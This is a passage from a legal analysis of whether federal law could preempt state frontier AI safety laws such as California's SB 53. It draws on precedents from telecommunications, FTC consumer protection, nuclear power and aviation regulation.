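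By then the FCC had again reversed itself and restored the 2015 classification. On January 2, 2025, the Sixth Circuit set that order aside in *In re MCP No. 185*, holding that broadband is an information service under the best reading of the statute. The Supreme Court had ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes six months earlier, in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo*. Internet providers won the case, but the ruling strengthened the states' position. Under *Mozilla*, the FCC had lacked power over broadband because of its own classification decision, which a later FCC could reverse. If the Sixth Circuit is right, the limit comes from the statute and only Congress can change it.

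The Eighth Circuit took the opposite approach in *Charter Advanced Services v. Lange* (2018). It stopped Minnesota from regulating an internet-based telephone service, reasoning that any state regulation of an information service conflicts with a federal policy of nonregulation. When the Supreme Court declined to hear Minnesota's appeal in 2019, Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that such a policy counts as "Law" under the Supremacy Clause. A company challenging a state AI law would cite *Charter*, but the argument would have a better chance against Illinois's law than against California's or New York's. The Ninth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in California and the Second Circuit's bind those in New York, while Illinois is in the Seventh Circuit.

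Federal inaction can still preempt state law after the net neutrality cases. In *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a state's regulation of wholesale electricity rates but said that a federal decision to leave an area unregulated can displace state law as fully as a decision to regulate it. The agency must have had the power to make that decision. The executive branch's preference for lightly regulated AI has a weaker claim to preempt state law than the FCC's 2018 order did, because the FCC at least administered a statute about the industry it wanted to protect. If Congress lets an agency set safety rules for frontier models, and the agency considers mandatory incident reports and rejects them, the states will no longer be able to rely on *Mozilla*.

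### Cell towers and phone radiation

Telecommunications law also has a federal safety standard that states usually cannot make stricter. Phones and towers emit radio-frequency (RF) energy, which some people fear harms health. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress told the FCC to complete its rules on these emissions. It also barred state and local governments from regulating the placement, construction or modification of wireless facilities because of their emissions, so long as the facilities meet the FCC's limits. A town therefore cannot refuse a tower that meets the federal limit on the grounds that the limit is too weak.

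The bar can also cover indirect methods. In a September 2025 proposal on wireless networks, the FCC (2025) asked whether it should override local rules that keep antennas a set distance from homes to limit exposure to emissions, and whether it should restrict local testing requirements. One of its examples was Fountain Hills, Arizona, which may send an engineer to test emissions unannounced at the operator's expense. The tests only check compliance with the federal limit, but the FCC treats them as a possible intrusion. Illinois's annual audits of frontier developers currently check whether a company follows its own framework. They could face a similar challenge if a federal agency set safety limits for models and the audits began to check compliance with those limits.

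The tower provision does not mention phones, and courts have disagreed about whether people can sue over them. In *Pinney v. Nokia* (2005), the Fourth Circuit let buyers sue manufacturers for selling phones without headsets that would have reduced exposure, partly because Congress had addressed towers but not phones in that provision. The Third Circuit dismissed a similar Pennsylvania suit in *Farina v. Nokia* (2010). It reasoned that the FCC's limit for phones balanced safety against the needs of a national wireless network, and that a jury that found a compliant phone unreasonably dangerous would be replacing that balance with its own. In *Cohen v. Apple* (2022), iPhone owners alleged that their phones exceeded the federal limit when carried against the body and that Apple should have warned them. The Ninth Circuit held that the FCC's rules preempted these claims too.

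From 2016, Berkeley, California, required phone shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The Ninth Circuit twice refused to block the ordinance, most recently in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), because it saw the notice as consistent with what the FCC already required manufacturers to disclose. The FCC then told the trial court that the notice exaggerated the danger and would mislead people, and in 2020 Judge Edward Chen held the ordinance preempted. The state frontier laws also rely largely on disclosure, and after Berkeley a state cannot assume that a duty to publish information is safe from preemption merely because it does not regulate the product itself. But the FCC's objection counted in Berkeley because the notice could contradict a federal exposure limit adopted under a statute, and no federal agency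 has set a limit on how dangerous an AI model may be.

Outside radio emissions, Congress left the states substantial authority. The section that bars refusals based on emissions otherwise preserves local zoning power, so a town may reject a tower for its height or appearance if it follows the required procedures. States may not regulate the rates of mobile phone companies or their entry into the market, but they may regulate "other terms and conditions" of service, such as billing. Section 253 stops states from prohibiting telecommunications services, but it also has a savings clause. As the FCC's *Build America* (2026) sets out, states may impose competitively neutral requirements that are necessary to protect public safety and welfare or the rights of consumers.

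Congress thus took one named risk, RF emissions, out of state and local control over towers and told a federal agency to set the limit. It did neither for billing, where the states kept their power. It has also done neither for catastrophic AI risk, so a court applying the RF cases to SB 53 would find no federal limit that the state law undercuts.

### What the FCC has asked and proposed

The FCC considered state AI laws in two proceedings in September 2025, before the president's order on the subject. In its wireless proposal, it noted that mobile operators use AI to manage their networks and asked whether state AI rules might effectively prohibit them from providing service. It also asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for preempting such rules, according to HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). In a parallel inquiry, it asked much the same question about wired networks.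 The request for legal theories suggests that the FCC was unsure of its authority.

The FCC's main candidate for authority to override state AI laws is Section 253 of the Communications Act. Subsection (a) overrides any state or local requirement that prohibits, or has the effect of prohibiting, any entity from providing a telecommunications service, and subsection (d) directs the FCC to preempt such requirements after public comment. A requirement can have that effect without being an outright ban, because the FCC asks whether it "materially inhibits" a provider. The FCC reaffirmed this test in 2018, and the Ninth Circuit upheld that approach in *City of Portland v. United States* (2020). INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, urged the FCC to use subsection (d) wherever state AI laws effectively prohibit telecommunications services. It also asked the FCC to confirm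 that Section 253 protects a fiber line that carries AI applications along with telecommunications.

The argument would work for some laws. Suppose a state required a human to approve every AI decision that affects more than a thousand people. A carrier's software reroutes traffic within a fraction of a second when a cable fails, and waiting for approval would leave customers without service. The FCC could plausibly preempt the rule for that carrier's network. Since subsection (d) allows preemption only as far as necessary to correct the violation, the rule would still bind a bank or a hospital.

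Applying Section 253 to the development of models is much harder. The FCC would have to show that requiring a developer such as OpenAI to publish a safety framework so impairs the models available to carriers that it effectively prohibits telephone service. Nothing in SB 53 stops a carrier from buying or using a model. An AI developer is also not providing a telecommunications service. The Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content, and a chatbot produces new content. Even if a court accepted the rest of the argument, the state could invoke the savings clause for public safety.

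The FCC also cannot rely on the fact that users reach AI models over wires and radio. It once ordered makers of television receivers to include technology that would stop viewers from redistributing digital broadcasts. In *American Library Association v. FCC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit struck down the order because the agency's general jurisdiction covers devices only while they are sending or receiving a transmission, and the order governed what they did afterward. Training a model and testing it for dangerous capabilities are even further from transmission.

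California and other states (2026) raised similar objections in reply comments on the wireless proposal, arguing that it went far beyond the FCC's authority. The nineteen signatories included Illinois and Colorado but also Tennessee, where Republicans control the government. On the wired inquiry, the California Attorney General and others added the procedural complaint that the question was too broad for anyone to tell which laws were at risk. A coalition of local government associations, quoted by Telecompetitor, argued that rules covering banks, hospitals and employers do not become telecommunications regulations "merely because telecommunications providers also use AI". That seems right for a general law, though the argument would not protect one that in practice stopped carriers from operating.

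In June 2026 the FCC turned the wired inquiry into proposed rules. The four proposals deal with permit delays, fees, payments in kind, and extra requirements that localities impose because a line may carry other services. None concerns state AI laws. The last proposal could matter to New York, because the FCC now gives state regulation of broadband rates as an example of a requirement it would presume unlawful, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Proposes National Standards for Wireline Access to Rights-of-Way* (2026). The FCC's ground would be that the same lines can carry telephone service, and it would be attempting through Section 253 what the Second Circuit refused to allow in *NYSTA*. The reply comment period ended on November 5. Even if a final rule survived in court, it would protect companies for building and running networks, not for training models.

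*FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that on December 12, 2025, FCC chair Brendan Carr said the agency would open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state rules. Such a standard would threaten the state frontier laws more directly, because it would cover the same ground as SB 53 and the RAISE Act. There was no public sign of the proceeding by early December 2026. The FCC would also need authority over AI developers to adopt the standard, and no provision of the Communications Act gives it that authority.

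The FCC has a stronger claim to override states on old telephone networks. In a March 2026 order, the FCC (2026) declared that state rules conflict with federal law if they force a company to keep running an outdated service after the FCC has approved its closure. Section 214 of the Act gives the agency the power to approve closures, so a state that forbids an approved closure contradicts a decision the FCC had authority to make. States can dispute how far the order goes, but they cannot argue that its subject is outside the FCC's authority.

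### The FTC's deception theory

The FTC has broader jurisdiction over AI companies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries, and a developer that lies to customers about its model can violate it. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comment on a proposal, *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The executive order had directed the commission to explain when Section 5 preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs.

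The FTC reasons that AI companies lead users to expect answers that aim to be accurate. A company that secretly trains its model to pursue another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives those users, and it cannot excuse the deception by saying that a state law pushed it to do so. A state law that required the deception would therefore conflict with Section 5. The FTC (2026) gives Colorado's AI act as an example and describes such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". It concedes that the FTC Act contains no express preemption clause.

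The FTC would be right if a state ordered companies to deceive their customers, but such a state is hard to find. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, favors national AI rules over a patchwork of state ones, yet it told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to obey Section 5 as well. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and a state law makes the developer liable if the rankings are discriminatory. The developer can adjust the model and tell the employer plainly what it changed and why. It would then have tried to satisfy the state law without deceiving anyone.

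The FTC accepts that honest disclosure can prevent a violation, which weakens its case that state and federal law conflict. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) identifies a better argument for the agency. Disclosure buried in terms of service may not be enough under the proposal, and a model's adjustments can be hard to explain fully. The FTC could therefore argue that a law like Colorado's makes hidden distortion more likely and so obstructs the purpose of Section 5, even though a careful company could comply with both. But Congress has let state consumer protection laws operate alongside the FTC Act for decades, and ICLE argues that little in the text of such a general prohibition suggests a purpose of displacing them. If some companies respond to state liability by deceiving people, the FTC can sue those companies without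 displacing the state law.

The document is also weak because it is a policy statement, which is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, as the law firm BCLP (2026) pointed out. The FTC's well-known statements on unfairness and deception carried weight because they summarized decided cases. The technology policy group TechFreedom (2026) wrote in March that none of the FTC's AI consumer protection cases appeared to have produced a decision on the merits, so there were no rulings to summarize. After *Loper Bright*, a judge would consider the FTC's reading of Section 5 but would not have to accept it.

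An older case suggests that even a formal FTC rule might not override state law. In 1989 the FTC adopted a rule against several kinds of state restrictions on optometrists, such as bans on practicing inside a retail store, because it believed they raised consumer prices. The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *California State Board of Optometry v. FTC* (1990). It held that a state acting as a sovereign is not one of the "persons" the FTC Act allows the agency to regulate, and that Congress had not clearly authorized the FTC to override state laws by declaring them unfair. The FTC can answer that it now proposes to regulate developers rather than states. That distinction would help it punish a deceptive company, but *Optometry* would still be an obstacle to a claim that the FTC can displace the state law itself.

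Colorado replaced its law with a narrower one in May 2026, and the FTC's statement remained a proposal in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Neither the FCC nor the FTC had obtained a court ruling supporting its theory.

Section 5 can apply to some decisions made during model development, since the FTC's concern includes how a company trains a model to answer. But its application depends on what the company leads customers to believe, and it does not give the FTC general authority over whether a model is safe to build. The state frontier laws give the agency little to object to as deceptive. They do not tell developers to make any answer less accurate, and SB 53 itself prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer might well train its model to refuse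 requests for help with a nerve agent, and a user might object that the model did not do what was asked. If the company's published framework and product information explain the refusals, the state's disclosure duty helps the company comply with Section 5.

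## Is the state law a safety law? The test from nuclear power

If Congress gave a federal agency general authority over the safety of AI models, courts would have to decide which state laws were still valid. They have faced the same problem with nuclear power for more than fifty years. Congress gave a federal agency control of radiation safety and left other decisions about power plants to the states, so many cases have depended on why a state passed its law. A state may halt new reactors to protect customers from high electricity costs, but it will probably lose in court if it halts them to protect residents from radiation.

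### How Congress divided the subject

Nuclear technology was a federal monopoly until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and run reactors under federal licenses. Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission exclusive authority to license the possession and use of nuclear materials, an authority now held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). State utility commissions already decided whether a region needed another power station and what its electricity should cost. The Act gave the federal commission no power over those decisions, and section 271 preserved the states' authority to make them.

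In 1959 Congress added section 274, under which the NRC can hand some safety regulation to a state by agreement with its governor, if the state's program is compatible with the NRC's. Most states, including California, have signed an agreement. An agreement can cover materials such as the radioactive materials hospitals use and amounts of nuclear fuel too small to sustain a chain reaction, but the NRC may not hand over the regulation of reactors.

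Section 274(k) adds that nothing in the section affects a state's authority "to regulate activities for purposes other than protection against radiation hazards". Congress wrote this to reassure the states that the new agreements did not reduce their authority, but companies have since relied on the same words to argue that a state may not regulate nuclear activities to protect people from radiation.

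In an early case, there was little doubt that the state's rule was meant for safety. Minnesota's pollution agency gave a new nuclear plant at Monticello a permit with tighter limits on radioactive discharges than the federal ones. In *Northern States Power v. Minnesota* (1971), the Eighth Circuit struck the limits down. Congress had let states take over some safety powers by agreement, but not power over reactors. The court reasoned that Congress would not have done this if states could already regulate reactor safety without an agreement. The plant could have met both sets of limits by obeying the stricter one, but Minnesota's limits were still invalid because the state had no authority over the subject. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1972 without writing an opinion.

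Congress later gave some of this power back to the states. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 allow them to set stricter limits than the NRC's on radioactive emissions into the air. A federal safety field can therefore have exceptions, but Minnesota could not set its own stricter limits until Congress created this one.

### California's moratorium on new reactors

The purpose test comes mainly from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Used reactor fuel stays radioactive for thousands of years, and in the 1970s the country had no permanent place to put it, so utilities stored it in pools beside their reactors. If a pool filled up, the reactor might have to shut down, leaving an expensive plant idle. In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until a state commission found that the federal government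 had approved a working method of permanent disposal. Two utilities sued, and the federal government took their side.

Their first argument was field preemption. Justice Byron White, writing for seven justices, agreed that the federal government had "occupied the entire field of nuclear safety concerns", apart from powers Congress had expressly given the states. A moratorium based on fear of radiation would fall within that field. White also wrote that a state could not regulate how a plant is built or operated, even for economic reasons, because the NRC has exclusive authority over both. But the states had kept their traditional authority to decide whether a plant was needed and whether it made economic sense.

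California's reason for the moratorium therefore decided the case. The state said it was worried about cost, and an Assembly committee had called the waste problem "largely economic or the result of poor planning, not safety related". The text of the law was consistent with that reason, because it required only that an approved disposal method exist and left the federal government to judge whether the method was safe. The utilities objected that the law did not mention the cost of disposal, but White answered that nobody could estimate the cost until the government had chosen a method.

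The utilities also pointed to Proposition 15, a ballot measure with a similar moratorium that openly referred to harm to California's people and land. The legislature had passed its own law as an alternative, and voters rejected the proposition in June 1976. White refused to attribute the failed measure's motives to the legislature's law. He was reluctant to search for hidden motives in general, since legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. The search would also have achieved little, because California could still have stopped every new reactor by finding each proposed plant uneconomic.

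The second argument was that the moratorium conflicted with federal decisions about waste. The NRC had concluded in 1977 that it could safely keep licensing reactors during the search for a disposal site. White replied that the NRC had decided only that new plants were safe, not that they were a good investment, and that a federal license does not oblige a utility to build anything. Congress also passed a nuclear waste law in 1982, after the Ninth Circuit had ruled for California. The Senate's version would have treated conditions like California's as satisfied. The House removed that language, and the bill's manager there said the aim was to avoid preemption.

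Finally, the utilities argued that California was obstructing the federal goal of developing nuclear power. White agreed that promoting nuclear power was a primary purpose of the Act, but he found that Congress had not pursued it "at all costs" and had left the states enough authority to slow or even stop nuclear development for economic reasons. Opponents of state AI laws similarly argue that those laws obstruct the federal goal of American dominance in AI. Their position is weaker than the utilities' was, because the utilities lost even though Congress had written the promotion of nuclear power into a statute.

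Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, agreed that California should win but thought its motive should not matter. In his view, Congress had taken over only the question of how to build and run a reactor safely, and each state could still refuse to have reactors at all, even out of fear of a meltdown. Congress had made nuclear power available, he argued, without requiring any state to accept it. He also warned of a gap in regulation, because the NRC does not compare the dangers of a reactor with those of a coal plant or a dam, and under White's approach a state making that comparison would have to ignore what makes nuclear power distinctive.

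Blackmun's rule would be easier to apply, because a judge can usually tell a ban on construction from a rule about how to build. White's rule prevents a state from overruling the federal safety judgment by banning all new plants, but it gives legislators a reason to describe their safety concerns as economic ones.

### Vermont's legislative record

Vermont's legislators did roughly that. The state's only nuclear plant, Vermont Yankee, had a federal license that ran until March 2012. A 2006 state law barred the plant from operating after that date unless the legislature voted to allow it. The NRC renewed the license for twenty years in 2011, but the legislature did not approve continued operation, and the plant's owner, Entergy, sued.

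Vermont argued that it was concerned with the state's need for power and the economic effects of storing waste. In *Entergy Nuclear Vermont Yankee v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit did not believe it. The record included a remark that Judge Kenneth Karas (2025) quoted in *Holtec International v. The State of New York*: "Okay, let's find another word for safety". Another speaker explained that only federal officials were allowed to think about safety, so the people in the room carefully avoided the word. The court found a consistent effort by those responsible for the law to disguise its purpose, and affirmed that federal law preempted it. (Entergy announced about two weeks later that it would close the plant anyway, for financial reasons.)

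In *Pacific Gas*, the committee report, the text of the law and the state's arguments in court all supported an economic purpose. In Vermont, the people who drafted and passed the law had repeatedly discussed radiation safety, and the economic findings looked like a cover. A few stray remarks about safety would not have been enough to show a safety purpose. The Second Circuit was also unwilling to accept a statute's stated purpose without further inquiry, because any legislature could then escape federal law by publishing a report that mentioned some permitted goal.

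### Virginia's ban on uranium mining

Six years later the Supreme Court split three ways on how far judges should look into a state's motive. A company wanted to mine the country's largest known uranium deposit, about 119 million pounds of ore under Coles Hill, Virginia. The state had banned uranium mining since the early 1980s. Congress gave the NRC no authority over mining on private land, but the agency does regulate milling, which turns ore into a usable concentrate, and storage of the radioactive waste, known as tailings. Both usually take place near the mine. The company alleged that Virginia's real aim was to keep out milling and tailings storage because the state disagreed with the federal safety rules for them.

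The case was still at an early stage, and Virginia had not contested that allegation. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore assumed in *Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) that the state had a forbidden motive, but still ruled for Virginia by six votes to three.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Brett Kavanaugh, wrote that field preemption usually depends on "what the State did, not why it did it". He thought that examining motives would push legislators toward secrecy and could lead to governors and lawmakers testifying about their private reasons. It might also mean that only one of two identical state laws survived. Gorsuch read section 274(k) as a protection for state power, so he thought it did not let judges examine the purpose of a law on a subject outside the NRC's control.

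Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, agreed with the result and much of the reading of the Act. She did not join Gorsuch's discussion of motive, which she thought went well beyond the case. She relied instead on the fact that Virginia had regulated mining, which Congress left to the states. A state may regulate an early step within its own authority even if a later step falls in a field reserved to the federal government. She accepted that judges may sometimes need to ask why a state passed a law, and said it was unsurprising that the Court had done so in *Pacific Gas*, where the law concerned reactor construction.

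Chief Justice John Roberts dissented, joined by Justices Stephen Breyer and Samuel Alito. He would have held that states may not use a power they have in order to regulate something they have no authority to regulate. Under the majority's approach, he wrote, a state could undercut federal safety decisions as long as it was not "boneheaded enough to express its real purpose in the statute".

Roberts's best example was Utah, which tried to keep a nuclear waste storage site off an Indian reservation. Its laws restricted the police, fire and garbage services that a county could provide to the site, and removed the limited liability of shareholders in the company running it. These laws were written as ordinary rules about local government and corporations, but in *Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians v. Nielson* (2004), the Tenth Circuit held that federal law preempted them. Neither Gorsuch nor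 Ginsburg said whether that decision would still be right.

No opinion in *Virginia Uranium* had five votes for its reasoning, but the opinions overlap enough to show what remains of the purpose test. Six justices refused to examine the motive behind a law about an activity that Congress had left to the states. All three opinions allow some examination of purpose when a state regulates an activity that the Act reserves to the NRC, though Gorsuch plainly wanted to keep it narrow. Laws like Utah's are harder to judge because they regulate something ordinary but seem designed to control a federally regulated activity. Ginsburg and Breyer have since left the Court, so the 2019 votes are an uncertain guide to how it would rule on such a law.

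### New York's ban on discharges at Indian Point

The most recent test comes from the Indian Point nuclear plant on the Hudson River north of New York City, whose last reactor shut down in 2021. Holtec, the company dismantling the site, planned to treat the plant's contaminated water and release it into the river, as earlier operators had done under their federal licenses. Treatment cannot practically remove tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The estimated public dose from the plant's liquid discharges was about 0.025 millirem, a thousandth of the 25-millirem limit.

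New York banned the release in August 2023. An early bill by State Senator Peter Harckham would have prohibited radiological discharges into any of the state's waters, and his memorandum for it cited health risks as well as property values. The bill that passed covered only discharges from dismantling nuclear plants along the Hudson, and its findings dealt with property values and economic development. The ban also applied only where federal law did not preempt it. Holtec sued in April 2024.

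Karas first considered the law's purpose, because the NRC regulates the disposal of this kind of waste. Harckham had told the Senate that federal law preempted state rules on health effects, and that his bill relied on section 274(k) and *Pacific Gas* instead. He and the Assembly sponsor said repeatedly that they were trying to prevent economic harm. Holtec argued that any economic harm would come from public fear of radiation, so the law was a safety law. Karas found the question "a close call" but sided with New York. He thought the sponsors were openly trying to use a power they believed *Pacific Gas* had left them, whereas Vermont's legislators had hidden their real concern. He gave little weight to Harckham's earlier bill, just as White had refused to be guided by Proposition 15.

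New York still lost, because Karas held that even a state law with a permitted purpose is preempted if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on a nuclear operator's decisions about radiological safety. That test comes from the whistleblower case *English v. General Electric* (1990). The ban prevented Holtec from using a disposal method that federal regulators accept, so the company would have to choose another, such as letting the water evaporate, storing it in vented tanks, or mixing it with clay and sending it away by truck or train. New York argued that the alternatives were safe too. Karas answered that the test concerns the effect on the operator's decisions, so Holtec did not have to prove that the ban made anyone less safe.

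New York appealed in October 2025 (Goldberg 2025, *NY Appeals Ruling That Nuke Discharge Law Is Preempted*). The Second Circuit had not yet heard oral argument in late June 2026, according to Engineering News-Record's *Holtec's Indian Point Nuclear Plant Cleanup Awaits Crucial Water Release Verdict*, and it seems not to have ruled by early December. Averbach (2026), in *Why Nuclear Licensees Must Watch 2nd Circ.'s Holtec Review*, describes the question as whether New York can ban such disposal even when it complies with an NRC license.

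The appeal matters because section 274(k) protects much less under Karas's reading. Almost any effective state rule about nuclear waste will make an operator change its plans. If that is enough to preempt the rule, an economic purpose will rarely save it. The Second Circuit could narrow the test by requiring proof that a state law changes the level of radiation protection. But Karas has a fair argument from *Pacific Gas*. White allowed California to refuse new plants but said the state could not control how plants operated, and a rule about where a plant's radioactive water may go is much closer to controlling operation.

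Massachusetts has taken a different approach against the same company, Holtec, which wants to release water from the closed Pilgrim plant into Cape Cod Bay. The state refused permission under a general law that protects ocean sanctuaries from many kinds of waste. Holtec's appeal to the state environmental agency concerned only non-radiological pollutants, because the NRC has jurisdiction over radioactive waste, according to NHPR's *After six months, no decision on Pilgrim radioactive water disposal* (2026). Holtec lost that appeal in September, as Barnes (2026) reported in *Pilgrim nuclear plant loses appeal on releasing radioactive water*.

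Holtec argues that the Atomic Energy Act preempts this refusal as well. Massachusetts has a better claim than New York to a non-safety purpose, since its law covers ordinary commercial waste and does not single out nuclear plants. But the practical effect on Holtec is much the same, and under Karas's approach that effect could defeat the refusal, unless Holtec can first remove the other pollutants and leave the state no ground for refusing.

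### What a nuclear-style statute would do to the state frontier laws

If Congress required a federal license to train or release a frontier model, gave one agency exclusive authority over catastrophic risk, and let the states regulate AI only for other purposes, the state frontier laws would be highly vulnerable to a preemption challenge. A challenger could find evidence of a safety purpose in the laws themselves, without searching for careless remarks by legislators. New York put "safety" in the name of its act, and all three states wrote their main duties around preventing mass casualties and similar disasters.

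A state is unlikely to succeed in arguing that part of its law is economic because its definition of catastrophic risk also covers $1 billion in property damage. A reactor accident would destroy property too, but a rule against reactor accidents is still a safety regulation. In *Pacific Gas*, California was worried about idle plants and wasted investment, which could occur even if no radiation escaped. The closest AI equivalent would be a concern that a utility might build power lines for a data center that closes before customers have recovered the cost.

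Re-enacting the same duties with new findings about jobs or property values would not help much either. The existing laws would be evidence of the state's original purpose, and judges who follow *Shumlin* would not have to accept the new explanation. Even if they did, the state could still lose under *Holtec*, because a requirement to follow a published safety framework directly affects a developer's safety decisions, whatever the legislature's reason for imposing it. A duty to report an incident afterward interferes less with those decisions, but its purpose would still be safety.

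The nuclear power test does not apply to SB 53 today because no federal law occupies the field of frontier AI safety. A judge therefore has no reason to ask whether SB 53's purpose is safety or economics, at least for field preemption. The declared safety purpose currently helps the states by supporting the presumption against preemption, but it would count against them if Congress passed a statute modeled on the Atomic Energy Act.

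Congress could also copy the agreements in section 274. A federal agency might keep control of tests for the most dangerous capabilities and let California run incident reporting or audits under compatible rules. States would then hold those powers by federal permission and on federal terms.

### Electricity, land use and procurement

Even under a nuclear-style statute, states could still regulate for reasons other than model safety. Electricity is the clearest example, because *Pacific Gas* confirmed the states' authority to decide whether new power plants are needed and what rates customers pay. Federal regulators control interstate transmission and wholesale sales, but states largely decide how local utilities serve their customers and who pays for it. A state could refuse to connect any new customer that needs more than 100 megawatts until the local utility has enough generating capacity.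 If that delayed an AI data center, the developer would have no better preemption claim than a steelmaker facing the same delay.

Suppose the state applies the rule only to data centers that train frontier models. Two companies each want 300 megawatts, one to train a model and the other to stream video, but only the first has to wait. The state would need to show a real electrical difference between them, such as sudden swings in demand during training. Otherwise, a judge could reasonably conclude that the state was concerned about the model. That conclusion would be even easier to reach if the utility commission offered to connect the first company once it accepted an outside safety audit, because auditing a model doesn't affect the electricity supply.

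*Virginia Uranium* might protect some state laws even if their safety motive were obvious. If Congress let the federal agency regulate models but not data centers, a state that banned large data centers could argue that it had regulated only an earlier step that remained under state control, as Virginia did with mining. Six justices accepted Virginia's argument in 2019. The state's argument would be much weaker if the federal license also covered the training site, because the state would then be prohibiting something the agency had approved, and the case would resemble *Pacific Gas*. How Congress defined the licensed activity could therefore matter as much as the state legislature's stated reasons.

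Local land-use rules raise the same problem on a smaller scale. A county can limit a data center's noise, water use and diesel generators, and can refuse a site that does not meet the limits. It would have trouble defending a refusal if it had just approved an identical building for ordinary cloud computing and officials had focused on rogue AI at the hearing. Denying fire protection to a site because of the models trained there would closely resemble Utah's laws in *Skull Valley*. Special charges are risky too. Vermont required a payment to a state clean energy fund as a condition of building storage for used fuel. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power v. Entergy* (2012), the Federal Circuit treated that payment as a possible intrusion on radiological safety, because the cost could easily deter a company from building storage that federal law encourages.

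These powers also belong to whichever state has the data center. Tennessee could delay a training site for lack of electricity, but California could not use its grid rules to stop a San Francisco company from training a model in Tennessee.

A state's power over procurement depends less on geography. A state can usually choose what it buys, and courts allow it to set conditions that a private customer might want. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Supreme Court let a Massachusetts agency require contractors on a cleanup project to follow a labor agreement, because the agency was trying to finish its own project efficiently. But in *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Court struck down Wisconsin's ban on buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labor law, because the state was using its purchases to punish conduct that Congress had left to federal authorities.

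Both cases were about labor law, but lower courts have applied the same distinction elsewhere, including to vehicle emissions. A California hospital system that buys a model to summarize patient records could require test results for that model and prompt notice of security failures. But if California refused to buy even word-processing software from any company without a state-approved catastrophic risk plan covering every model the company trains, the condition would have little to do with the purchase. A court would probably treat that condition as safety regulation, which a federal statute like the nuclear one would preempt.

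## How wide is a federal safety field? Aviation and trucking

Congress was less explicit about aviation than about nuclear power. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 contains no provision that reserves safety to the federal government, yet several courts have held that states cannot set their own standards for how airlines fly. Those courts inferred a federal field from how Congress and its agency regulated aviation, and they still disagree about how wide it is. A federal AI safety statute that did not mention state law would raise the same problem.

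### A night curfew in Burbank

The leading case, *City of Burbank v. Lockheed Air Terminal* (1973), was about airport noise. Burbank, California, barred jets from taking off from the Hollywood-Burbank Airport between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. so that residents could sleep. The curfew affected only one regularly scheduled flight, which left for San Diego at 11:30 on Sunday nights. The airport's owner sued, and the Supreme Court struck down the curfew 5–4.

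Justice William Douglas accepted that Congress had enacted no express preemption clause and that states had traditionally controlled noise, but he inferred preemption from the "pervasive nature" of federal regulation. The 1958 Act had put the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of the airspace. The Noise Control Act of 1972 required the FAA to consult the Environmental Protection Agency on aircraft noise standards, and to weigh those standards against safety, cost and technical practicability. Douglas also quoted Justice Robert Jackson's statement in an earlier opinion that planes "move only by federal permission".

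Flights also depend on one another. If Burbank closes at 11 p.m., an airline may move a late departure to 10:45. If many towns adopt the same curfew, flights crowd into the hour before it, which worsens congestion, adds noise when it annoys people most, and leaves air traffic controllers less room to spread the traffic out. The FAA rejected a similar limit on night jets in Los Angeles in 1960, partly because such limits could disrupt air traffic across the country.

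The decision is open to criticism. Committee reports in both houses said the 1972 law would not change the balance between federal and local power, and Congress did not enact the Senate bill's express preemption section. The federal government itself argued against preemption, though it conceded that states could not manage the airspace. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, thought Congress had taken control of the design of quieter jets but not of airport hours. But he agreed that in 1958 Congress had wanted to regulate "all aspects of air safety", so the dissenters also treated air safety as a federal subject.

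Douglas left open whether a city that owned its airport could limit noise there. Rehnquist replied that Hollywood-Burbank was probably the only privately owned airport used by federally certified airlines. He found it hard to believe that Congress had meant to forbid curfews at that airport alone. Congress restricted public owners too in the Airport Noise and Capacity Act of 1990.

The current state frontier laws do not interfere with one another the way airport curfews would. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports does not make California's 15-day deadline harder to meet, since a developer can file both reports within 72 hours. An emergency shutdown power like the one California has recommended would be closer to a curfew. If a developer could not confine the shutdown to California, California's decision would take the model out of service everywhere.

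### How far the safety field extends

The broadest ruling is the Third Circuit's *Abdullah v. American Airlines, Inc.* (1999), which held that federal law had displaced state and territorial standards, including the Virgin Islands' standard of care, in "the entire field of aviation safety". The case arose from an American Airlines flight to Puerto Rico in August 1991. The first officer saw bad weather ahead, switched on the seatbelt sign and warned the flight attendants, but nobody told the passengers to expect turbulence, and several were seriously hurt. A jury in the Virgin Islands had awarded more than $2 million under the territory's ordinary negligence law.

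The court relied heavily on Congress's wish for a single regulator. Congress had passed the 1958 Act after fatal collisions between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules. The House report included a letter in which an official urged that "one agency alone" issue safety regulations. The FAA went on to license pilots and regulate their duties before and during flight.

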